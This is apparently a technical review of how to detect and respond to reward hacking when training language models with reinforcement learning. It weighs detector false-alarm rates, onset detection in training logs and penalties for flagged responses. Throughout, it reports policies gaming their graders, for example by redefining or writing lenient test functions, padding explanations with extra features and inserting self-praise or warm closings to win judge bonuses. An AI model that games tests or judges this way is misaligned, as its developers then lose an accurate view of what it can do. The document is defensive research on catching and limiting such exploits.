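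A judge's error rates can also change between versions of one system. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on coding agents with the results of running the code's tests. The judges accepted more capable agents' failed attempts more often. Correcting the verdicts on a new version with error rates measured on the old one raised the average error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 percentage points without correction to 19.5. Because a policy also changes throughout training, developers need fresh human labels on the current policy's responses, and should estimate the judge's error rates separately for flagged and unflagged responses.

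### Missing evidence on genuine improvements

The false positive rate that matters most for training is how often a method flags responses that people prefer to the reference model's. No published study appears to report this rate for disagreement among reward models, low likelihood, feature distance or prediction error.

The published false-alarm rates come from easier or different cases. Quan and colleagues report rates for language models reading whole transcripts, not for any of these signals. Their clean responses are examples of a task done honestly, and an honest response needn't be better than a reference model's answer. Among the detectors tested on every data source, the four strongest were 10.7–15.9 percentage points less accurate on records of agents using tools than on the other data. Beigi and colleagues' matched test of the Auditor took its genuine responses from preference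 data, not from an optimized policy.

An older experiment suggests that disagreement may often flag good responses. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) tracked the disagreement among five reward models as a policy moved away from its starting point. Disagreement rose rapidly up to a KL divergence of 50, which made responses with high gold scores hard to tell from those of over-optimized policies at divergences of roughly 50 to 100. Training the five models to differ more made the rise more gradual. The experiment compared stages of training, so it doesn't provide a false positive rate.

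Written rules can have very high false-alarm rates if the developer flags every reply that matches one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe habits that a reward model seemed to encourage in a counseling model. After the counseling model was trained on the reward alone, over 90% of its replies showed at least one of these habits. If half of the replies were good, flagging every match would have flagged at least 80% of the good ones. Baldo and colleagues note that a habit needn't be a fault in a single reply. For example, starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but the trained model did so in about 60% of its replies.

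The evidence is missing partly because of cost. Dai and colleagues note that nearly all studies of overoptimization use a reward model as the gold standard, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. A gold model could still give a first estimate, since it can score flagged and unflagged responses at little cost.

Math problems allow a test without human raters or model judges. A developer could collect correct solutions to problems that the reference model usually gets wrong, keep those with high proxy rewards and count how many the detector flags. Yu and colleagues used problems with known answers to test caution, but their main results give the accuracy of the selected answers, which reflects both the exploits and any correct solutions that caution rejected. Counting the rejected exploits and correct solutions separately would give a false positive rate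 for correct solutions, though not for open-ended writing, which has no answer key.

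## Reading flags over a training run

A flag that is too unreliable for judging one response can still help a developer follow a training run. If exploits make up a share $b$ of high-scoring responses, a detector with recall $\rho$ and false positive rate $f$ flags a share

$$s=\rho\,b+f\,(1-b)$$

With 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the detector flags 8.75% of responses when 5% are exploits, and 20% of responses when 20% are exploits. In the first case, more than half of the flags are wrong. But in a sample of 1,000 responses, chance rarely moves the flagged share by more than 2 percentage points, so a rise of 11 points means something has changed.

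The flagged share also reaches 20% if exploits stay at 5% and the false positive rate climbs to 17%. Successful training can raise the false positive rate, because better answers may differ more from the reference model's. Having people judge about 50 flagged responses from early in training and 50 from later would usually show which explanation is right. Precision would rise from 46% to 80% if exploits had spread, and fall to 20% if the detector had started flagging more good answers.

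Frequent checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a steady run has a 1% chance of crossing the alarm threshold at each check. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is 63%. Requiring three crossings in a row lowers that to about 0.01%.

### The outlier share

Miao and colleagues turned their feature-distance test into a measure of this kind, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). It is the share of a policy's responses with a p-value below 0.01. If the features of SFT responses follow a normal distribution, the MOP for those responses should be about 1% by construction.

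When Miao and colleagues trained policies against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. They point out that outliers appeared in plots of the features at the same time, but that is true by definition, since MOP counts outliers. Their GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence, because they show that the policies' win rates against the SFT model also fell markedly in the later stages of training.

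In an appendix experiment, MOP determines when to stop training a Llama 2 model. On both datasets tested, stopping early gave a much higher win rate than full training against the standard reward model, and also beat training with a KL penalty. The appendix doesn't give the MOP value that triggered the stop, so another team couldn't copy the rule exactly. The fully trained policy had deteriorated, so stopping at many earlier points would have given a better one. Comparing this rule with stopping at a fixed step chosen on another dataset would show how much MOP itself contributes.

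Miao and colleagues also used MOP to choose two weights, one on compression in the InfoRM reward model and one on a training penalty for feature distance. With either weight below 0.1, MOP rose late in training. At 0.1 and above it stayed low, so they chose 0.1, the smallest weight that worked. MOP can't set an upper limit, because a penalty strong enough to stop the policy from changing would also keep MOP low. MOP is also a weak check on the second weight, since the penalty directly reduces the distance that MOP depends on. Win rates judged by GPT-4 gave separate support, as they were also highest at 0.1 for both weights.

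### Choosing what to track

A trend is useful only if it tracks something the exploit changes. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules would allow or block a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A program can work out exactly which features justify the decision, so the team could compute the true reward for every explanation during training.

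One proxy reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize citing unnecessary features, and the policy learned to cite nearly everything. In one explanation from late in training, it cited eight features when three would have been enough. The proxy reward ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

The exploit was visible in the number of cited features, which rose above the level in every other run in the main experiments within the first third of training. Word counts remained unremarkable, so a developer who tracked only length would have missed it.

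The proxy reward didn't show whether the policy had learned an exploit either. In another run, the reward checked only whether the decision was right. It reached its maximum almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 training steps had no learning signal. The true reward drifted down slightly, to 0.714, but the policy didn't learn to pad its explanations.

With rubrics, too, the proxy can keep improving after quality has peaked. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports this pattern, along with steady growth in the set of criteria for which the proxy gives undeserved credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a warning signal that needs neither a stronger judge nor flags on single responses. The developer puts the rubric in the policy's prompt, samples ten responses to each of 300 questions, and computes their average log-probability per token with and without the rubric:

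$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

This self-internalization gap is normally negative because the responses are more likely when the rubric is present. As the gap approaches zero, what the policy writes without the rubric becomes more like what it would write with it.

In the study's medical and science runs, the gap kept closing until the end of training with the strong judge but stopped closing partway through with the weak one. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 training steps of the peak in a reference panel's score. The weak judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. Stopping earlier would have helped the medical policy trained with the weak judge, which did best on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

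The gap doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out. It kept improving with the strong judge, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

### Planting a known bias in a judge

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, so it is hard to say whether a warning came at the right time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting the error themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one language-model judge grades each response against a rubric, which gives the clean reward. A second judge looks only for a chosen shortcut and adds a bonus if it finds one:

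$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b,\qquad b\in\{0,1\}$$

The policy trains on the biased reward, and the team can track the clean reward separately. The clean reward is still a model's judgment. Two authors graded a sample of responses by hand, and their scores differed from it by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The four shortcuts were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the response itself, and a rigid layout. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each shortcut on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical questions), for eight runs in total.

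The definition of onset combines two measurements, each averaged over five training steps:

- **Reward gap:** the average difference between the biased and clean rewards reaches 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. With a bonus of 0.5, this means that 16%, 20% or 24% of responses earn it.
- **Shortcut prevalence:** among responses with a biased reward of at least 0.99, the share that contain the shortcut reaches 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. A pattern-matching rule identifies the shortcut.

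Each of the 12 combinations of thresholds gives a first step at which both conditions hold. The onset is the most common of these steps, or the earliest if there is a tie. The range runs from the earliest of these steps to the latest.

| Dataset and shortcut | Onset step | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
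| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, warm closing | None | – | – |
| HealthBench, layout | None | – | – |

In the last two runs, the biased and clean rewards stayed close together. Wang and colleagues suggest that these shortcuts were too rare in their datasets for the policy to discover them in time.

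Onset marks when a shortcut spreads, but the answers don't necessarily get worse then, because neither condition requires the clean reward to fall. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4. The self-praise model fell to 36.1, but the models that learned the word and closing shortcuts scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the original model even though both had exploited the judge. On VerInstruct, all three models that learned a shortcut ended below the original model on a test of instruction following.

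### Shortcuts that also appear in good answers

The odds ratio shows whether a shortcut was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. A response counts as successful if its clean reward is above 0.5, and the calculation uses only the first 60 steps, before any of the onsets:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{success})\,/\,P(\text{no shortcut}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{failure})\,/\,P(\text{no shortcut}\mid\text{failure})}$$

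If 10% of unsuccessful responses contain a shortcut, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of successful responses contain one, and an odds ratio of 1.09 means that about 10.8% do.

Shortcuts with higher odds ratios tended to take hold earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across the six runs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training reinforcing everything a successful answer contains. If good medical answers often end with an invitation to ask more questions, rewarding those answers makes the invitation more common even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise appears less often in good answers, so this effect reinforces it less.

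This makes early shortcuts hard to catch with a written rule. When the odds ratio is close to 1, a rule that matches the shortcut will flag successful and unsuccessful responses at nearly the same rate. For the VerInstruct words, it would flag successful responses slightly more often. The rule can still show that the phrase is spreading, but a match is almost no help in judging whether a particular answer is good.

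Six runs are too few to establish the relationship firmly. An odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a shortcut is, which could matter more. Wang and colleagues use rarity to explain the two runs without hacking, but they report no odds ratios for those runs. The size of the bonus also matters. For the HealthBench words, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

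### Finding the onset in training logs

Because the onsets were known, Wang and colleagues could test detectors that used only the logs a developer would normally have. These logs contained prompts, responses, rubrics and the biased reward, but not the clean reward or the bonus.

The team's detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model with tools for reading logs and running calculations. It compares early and late checkpoints and proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference. It then measures how often that shortcut appears at steps in between, and searches more closely around the steps where it becomes more frequent. The team compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on several models. They also tested two fixed monitors, which read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. One of the monitors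 also received the biased reward.

| Detector | Runs missed | Total distance from onset, in steps | Total distance outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 | 11 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 | 20 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 | 80 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 0 | 269 | 86 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 0 | 274 | 224 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 0 | 420 | 329 |
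| Fixed monitor | 3 | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) |
| Fixed monitor with reward | 3 | 300 (three runs) | 255 (three runs) |

These distances are small compared with those from a blind guess. Naming step 200 for every run would have given a total of 964.

Both fixed monitors, including the one that was given the reward, missed all three HealthBench runs. A medical answer that ends by inviting more questions looks normal on its own. It is suspicious only when nearly every answer ends that way and earlier ones didn't. The monitors were also inconsistent when the team repeated the test on four of the runs. The typical spread in the predicted onset was about 164 steps for the monitor without the reward, compared with 8 for RHDA on Qwen3.5-plus.

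RHDA did better than Claude Code on the same Qwen model, so its procedure or tools must have helped. Some of the gain may come from its tools that check for known kinds of exploit, and not only from comparing checkpoints. The comparison also has to include checkpoints from the middle of training. In a development test with another model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and placed the onset of an exploit at step 631, the end of the run, when it had actually begun around step 116.

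A detector can find roughly the right step and still give the wrong cause. RHDA on Qwen3.5-397B missed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench by only one step, but it described the exploit as a formatting template. A developer who wrote a rule from that description would have targeted the wrong feature.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested the detectors only on the six runs that developed hacking, and no appendix reports a test on a clean run. A detector that raised an alarm on every run would also have had no misses. The two runs without hacking and the runs trained without a bonus would have been suitable for testing false alarms.

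Some very early alarms suggest that false alarms on clean runs are a real problem. Claude Code with Haiku put the onset of HealthBench self-praise 302 steps too early and pointed to longer answers. With Opus, it put the onset in the VerInstruct layout run 180 steps too early and pointed to Markdown formatting. If ordinary changes in style triggered these alarms, similar changes could trigger them in a clean run.

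*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports false alarms on single records of a coding agent's work rather than over a training run. Detectors unanimously flagged 3.5% of benign records, so each detector must have flagged at least that many. Models detected exploits better when their reasoning compared the agent's behavior with legitimate alternatives.

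### Predicting the onset before training

All of these signals require a run to be under way. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict, before the run starts, when exploits will take over. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks, a much later point than in CHERRL.

The main experiments use programming problems with a loophole. The prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the program but doesn't show the function, so the model can write its own and make it easy to pass. For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and any other response. At each simulated training step, it draws responses using these probabilities, then updates the probabilities. Success with a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. The strength of these effects comes from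 fitting the simulator to real training runs.

The team fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. The recipes differed in problem order, learning rate and the number of responses sampled per problem.

| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
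| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Five real runs can do worse than a simulation because onset varies so much between repeated runs that a median of five is noisy. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because hacks never made up half of the responses and the scoring rule assigned the final step to every run. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

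The policy's initial rate of hacking predicted onset poorly. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the halfway point. Sampling more responses per problem led to an earlier onset, presumably because the policy found rare hacks sooner. Starting with easy problems also led to an earlier onset than many other problem orders did.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders and then trained real models with them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the share of correct, hack-free programs before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Fitting the simulator took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three real runs of the larger model, and each further prediction took almost no compute.

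The method needs reliable labels for the runs it is fitted on. Deng and colleagues got theirs from hidden tests, which open-ended writing doesn't have. Their labels also count a correct program as a hack if the model added an overly lenient test function. Some of the responses behind a predicted onset may therefore have earned their reward with a correct program.

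## What to do with a flagged response

A developer needs only a reliable trend in the flags to decide when to stop a training run. Acting on single responses is riskier because every false alarm then changes what the policy learns.

The effect of a flag depends on the action taken. Many training algorithms sample several responses to one prompt and compute each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four responses have rewards of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and a detector wrongly flags the first, which is the best.

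| Action on the first response | Its advantage | Advantages of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | 0, −1, −1 |
| Drop it from the batch | No update | +0.67, −0.33, −0.33 |
| Subtract 1 from its reward | +1.25 | +0.25, −0.75, −0.75 |
| Subtract 3 from its reward | −0.25 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 |
| Set its reward to zero | −1 | +1, 0, 0 |

If the developer drops a flagged response that has the highest reward, the policy learns nothing from it. If the developer sets its reward to zero, the policy learns to avoid it and to favor the second-best response instead. Subtracting a penalty of 1 still leaves the flagged response with the highest reward.

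Developers can also relabel a flagged response as the rejected response in a preference pair. This doesn't affect the current batch, but it changes the reward model that scores later batches.

### Review and dropping

False alarms do the least harm when flagged responses are sent for review, because each one wastes only the time it takes to read a response. In the earlier example with 875 flags, 400 of them correct, reviewers would read about 2.2 responses for every exploit. If they misjudged 11% of responses, they would confirm 356 exploits and 52 good responses. Precision would rise from 46% to 87%, but recall would fall from 80% to 71%.

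People are usually too slow to set rewards during training. A developer can hold flagged responses out of the batch until someone has read them, or have a language model review them under stricter instructions, as in the regrading step of *OPD Before RL*.

Dropping a response without review takes away an exploit's reward but does nothing to discourage it. Suppose exploits and good responses both have an advantage of +1, and zeroing the reward changes it to −1. For a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the average advantages are:

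| Action on flagged responses | Exploits | Good responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Drop | +0.2 | +0.95 |
| Set reward to zero | −0.6 | +0.9 |

Dropping flagged responses only slows the exploit's spread, because the fifth of exploits that the detector misses still receive full reward. Setting the reward of flagged responses to zero instead reverses the spread and only slightly lowers the average reward for good responses, though the reduction grows with the false positive rate. At a 20% false positive rate, good responses receive an average reward of 0.8 with dropping and 0.6 with zeroing.

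False alarms do the most damage on prompts where success is rare. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model on 16 responses to each of 16 prompts at every step. If only one of the 16 responses solves a problem and it is discarded because the detector flags it, the other 15 may all have the same reward. Their advantages are then zero, and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Setting the successful response's reward to zero has the same effect if failures also earn zero.

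Flagged responses can also be dropped before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* removed every example of cheating from the data for supervised fine-tuning. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward leveled off at about 0.78. The cheats were already known, so the result doesn't show how much harm false alarms would do. They probably do little harm if many similar good examples remain, and more if the detector removes nearly all examples of one approach.

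### Setting the reward to zero

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection, an AI company, gave zero reward to detected hacks while training a 501-billion-parameter model on software tasks. The system first ran the model's code changes in a separate environment so that the model couldn't tamper with the tests. If the changes passed, a language-model judge checked the code and the tests for evidence of cheating. Submissions it classified as successful hacks received zero reward. Submissions that failed the tests didn't need this check because they had no passing reward to lose.

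Reflection also removed tasks when new hacks appeared in a training run. For command-line tasks, an adversarial agent tried to earn full reward with an incomplete or incorrect solution, and the team discarded every task on which it succeeded. Wrongly removing a task does more harm than wrongly zeroing one response, because the policy can no longer learn from any good solution to that task. But developers have far fewer tasks than responses, so they can check each task more carefully. The description of the judge includes no error rates, so it is unclear how many honest solutions lost their reward.

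A simple calculation shows how many errors zeroing can tolerate. Suppose good responses and exploits would both earn a reward of 1. With recall $\rho$ and false positive rate $f$, a good response earns $1-f$ on average and an exploit earns $1-\rho$. The difference is

$$J=(1-f)-(1-\rho)=\rho-f$$

With 80% recall, $J$ (recall minus the false positive rate) is 0.75 at a false positive rate of 5% and 0.60 at 20%. *Checking the Checkers* describes theoretical work that predicts learning at a rate proportional to $J$ when $J$ is positive, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative.

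Experiments covered in the same review suggest that training can work despite many random false alarms. In one study, 38.5% of a large sample of answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct, but fixing these errors raised the trained model's final score only from 51.8 to 54.5. In a programming experiment with $J$ at 0.3, wrong acceptances were slightly worse than wrong rejections. The final score was 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

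The distribution of errors within a group also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reversed test results either for all the responses to a prompt or for individual responses. According to *Checking the Checkers*, reversing up to 15% of groups kept the best score within 2 points of normal, but reversing 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. False alarms usually affect only some responses in a group, so they resemble the more harmful case. However, the experiment also turned failures into passes, so false alarms alone might do less harm.

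A novelty detector's false alarms fall on good answers that differ from the reference model's. False alarms can also be concentrated on hard problems. In *Checking the Checkers*, one checker that worked without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If flagged responses got zero reward, a detector with that pattern of errors would remove the reward from about half of the correct responses to the hardest problems, where the policy has the most to learn.

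### Subtracting a fixed penalty

*Countdown-Code* tested fixed penalties on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to cheat. The penalties brought cheating below 20% of responses, and the true reward recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. Like the data filter, the penalties relied on knowing which responses were cheats. With a real detector, a larger penalty also makes each false alarm more harmful.

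Wong and colleagues calculated how a penalty changes the choice between cheating and honest work. Their programming environment gave 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but the model could cheat by redefining the test function. They simulated a 90%-accurate detector by reversing a random tenth of the true labels. With the penalty, the expected reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, given that about 35% of honest attempts succeeded.

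Both figures follow if all the code compiles and a flag costs 3 points. Cheating earns $3.5-0.9\times3=0.8$, and an honest attempt earns $0.5+0.35\times3-0.1\times3=1.25$. More generally, if honest attempts succeed with probability $s$ and a flag costs $p$ points, honest work earns more when

$$p>\frac{3(1-s)}{\rho-f}$$

In this example, the penalty has to exceed 2.4 points. If the detector flagged 30% of honest attempts instead of 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 3.25 points. A less precise detector therefore needs a larger penalty and applies it to more good responses. On harder problems, where only 10% of honest attempts succeed, the penalty has to exceed about 3.4 points even with the original detector.

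### Conservative ensemble scores

Instead of using a threshold, a developer can lower the reward in proportion to how suspicious a response looks. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores of $K$ reward models in 2023:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\bar r,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_k r_k,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2$$

The mean is vulnerable if one model greatly overrates a response. The worst-case score is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. The last formula subtracts a multiple of the variance, so it penalizes disagreement between the models. The table applies all three to the earlier answers about a wine stain, with $\lambda=0.5$.

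| Response | Three models' scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct answer | 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| Correct answer, then the question repeated five times | 1.6, −2.4, −0.4 | −0.4 | −2.4 | −1.73 |
| Unusually thorough, correct answer | 3.0, 1.6, 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.75 |

The target model alone ranks the repetitive answer above the short one, but all three combined scores rank the repetitive answer last. They also keep the thorough answer first, although the threshold on plain disagreement flagged it. Setting the thorough answer's reward to zero would have put it below the short answer. The variance penalty puts it there only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.9.

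Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five small reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to score the results. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models, or about 75% when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, averaging the five models' scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or penalizing variance between the scores did not.

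Reinforcement learning also required a KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.01, both conservative scores prevented overoptimization without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large.

Later results have been less consistent. Eisenstein and colleagues gained nothing by subtracting the standard deviation in best-of-64 summarization. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found that, compared with no penalty, the variance penalty lowered win rates on Reddit summaries for all four models they trained but raised them on general instructions for both models tested. They used three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, which may have weakened the ensemble, but using larger ones with one of the models they trained didn't help.

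### The latent-distance penalty

Miao and colleagues subtract a multiple of their detector's Mahalanobis distance, $d$, from the reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\gamma d$$

With 128 normally distributed features, a typical SFT response has a distance of about 11.3, and the 1% flagging threshold is about 13.0. At the preferred $\gamma$ of 0.1, a good response just past the threshold loses 0.17 points more than a typical one. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.17 shifts a 50% preference to about 54%, so a borderline false alarm has little effect. A good response at twice the typical distance loses 1.1 points more, which could easily change its rank.

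GPT-4 compared policies trained with this penalty against policies trained in other ways. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the penalized policy won and lost for Llama 2. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 66.3 won, 9.6 lost | 42.8 won, 16.1 lost |
| Ensemble mean | 50.9 won, 13.6 lost | 57.2 won, 10.5 lost |
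| Ensemble worst case | 45.5 won, 16.7 lost | 51.3 won, 14.9 lost |
| Ensemble mean minus variance | 50.3 won, 15.9 lost | 56.5 won, 10.8 lost |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0 won, 13.0 lost | 30.0 won, 24.2 lost |
| InfoRM with no penalty | 28.2 won, 24.2 lost | 39.2 won, 16.3 lost |

The wins over ensembles come mostly from the InfoRM reward model, not the penalty. Without the penalty, InfoRM beat the worst-case ensemble by 44.0% to 17.7% on helpfulness prompts. Adding the penalty made little difference there but helped more on harmlessness prompts, where Miao and colleagues saw more reward hacking.

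The comparison with the KL penalty is cleaner, because both policies use InfoRM. Across the four language models, the distance penalty won 51–62% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 13–17%. On harmlessness prompts it won 30–33% and lost 24–28%. This fits the argument that a KL penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. The win rates don't show how many good responses the distance penalty suppressed.

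### Advantage-sign robustness

Ono and colleagues propose a correction that needs only one reward model and none of its training data. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily a small error in the reward model could change a response's advantage from positive to negative, or the reverse. For response $j$ with last-layer features $h_j$, in a group with average features $\bar h$, the smallest change in the reward model's final weights that flips the sign of the advantage $A_j$ has size

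$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

The method then replaces the advantage with

$$\tilde A_j=\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\right)A_j$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of error to guard against. If $\Delta_j$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, the new advantage has the opposite sign. In an invented example with two features, the reward depends only on the first, and $\epsilon$ is 0.4.

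| Response | Features minus group average | Advantage | $\Delta$ | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | +2 | 1.00 | +1.20 |
| B | (1, 3) | +1 | 0.32 | −0.26 |
| C and D | (−1.5, −1.5) | −1.5 | 0.71 | −0.65 |

Response B has an above-average reward, but its features are far from the group's average, so the method trains the policy to avoid it. This is right if B is an exploit, but if B is a good answer that takes a new approach, the false alarm does as much harm as it would with a large penalty.

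Such reversals can be common. Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of each batch changes sign, and in one set of experiments that share was 40%. Reversing an update helps only if its original direction was more likely to be wrong than right. Ono and colleagues found that responses with a larger $\Delta$ agreed with the gold model's sign more often, which is evidence about individual responses and not just averages.

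The next table gives the percentage of responses after training that a gold judge preferred to reference answers. The judge was a larger reward model for the two smallest policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the others on the summarization task.

| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | Qwen2.5 3B, instructions |
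|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble mean minus variance | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Dai and colleagues' support rule | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues' last-layer uncertainty | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six columns and added almost no training time. The gains were largest with small reward models and limited preference data. It still needed the KL penalty, because the gold score collapsed when the KL coefficient was very small. Ono and colleagues tuned every method's settings using the gold judge's win rate. A developer without new labels couldn't do that and might get smaller gains.

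### Relabeling as a rejected response

Bukharin and colleagues added roughly 1,000 pairs to their preference data. The chosen response in each pair was an SFT response that scored above the SFT average for the same prompt, so that a poor answer didn't become the preferred one. They trained a reward model from scratch on the enlarged data, attacked it, added the new failures to the data and retrained. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

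Policies trained against the retrained reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. Their peak quality, as measured by a gold model, was only slightly higher. The main benefit was that quality fell less afterward. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the flagged responses were too similar to one another and the reward model overfitted to them.

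The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Each round requires another attacking policy and another reward model.

A false alarm does longer-lasting harm when the flagged response becomes the rejected half of a preference pair than under any other option. Dropping a good response affects one batch, but a mistaken pair trains the reward model to undervalue similar answers in every later batch. Such a pair can also have an unusually strong effect on training, because a Bradley-Terry reward model scales each pair's gradient by $\sigma(r_l-r_w)$, where $r_l$ and $r_w$ are the scores of the rejected and chosen responses. If a good flagged response scores 3 points above the SFT response it is paired with, this factor is 0.95. For an ordinary pair that the model already ranks correctly by 2 points, it is 0.12, about an eighth as large.

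Few of the pairs in the gold-model experiment were mistaken. In a test on 128 prompts, the gold model scored the flagged response below an ordinary one about 99% of the time. But if the flag's precision were only 20% on an ordinary policy, as in the earlier estimate for a 5% base rate, 800 of every 1,000 pairs would teach the wrong preference.

A thousand pairs are few enough for people to check, at least by sampling. Developers should also keep these pairs separate from the original data. If they later find mistakes, they can delete those pairs and retrain the reward model, though this won't change any policy already trained against the old one.

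### How precise the flag has to be

Suppose acting against an exploit brings a benefit $G$ and acting against a good response does harm $L$. With precision $a$, acting on flags pays off on average if

$$aG>(1-a)L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If the harm of acting on a good response equals the benefit of acting on an exploit, the precision of the flags has to exceed 50%. That is a reasonable starting point for dropping, which only removes the response from one batch. Zeroing the reward for a good response also makes the model produce it less often, so later batches offer fewer chances to correct the mistake. If that makes the harm three times the benefit, the minimum precision is 75%. For relabeling, if the harm is nine times the benefit, the minimum is 90%. Review takes one reading per flag, so if finding an exploit is worth ten readings, review is worthwhile when precision is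 above 10%.

No study has measured these ratios, so the percentages below are rough guides. Developers who value rare improvements highly should set them higher.

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Precision needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to review | One unnecessary reading | About 10% | Author's reasoning |
| Drop from the batch | One lost example | About 50% | Author's reasoning; *Countdown-Code* tested filtering only with known cheats |
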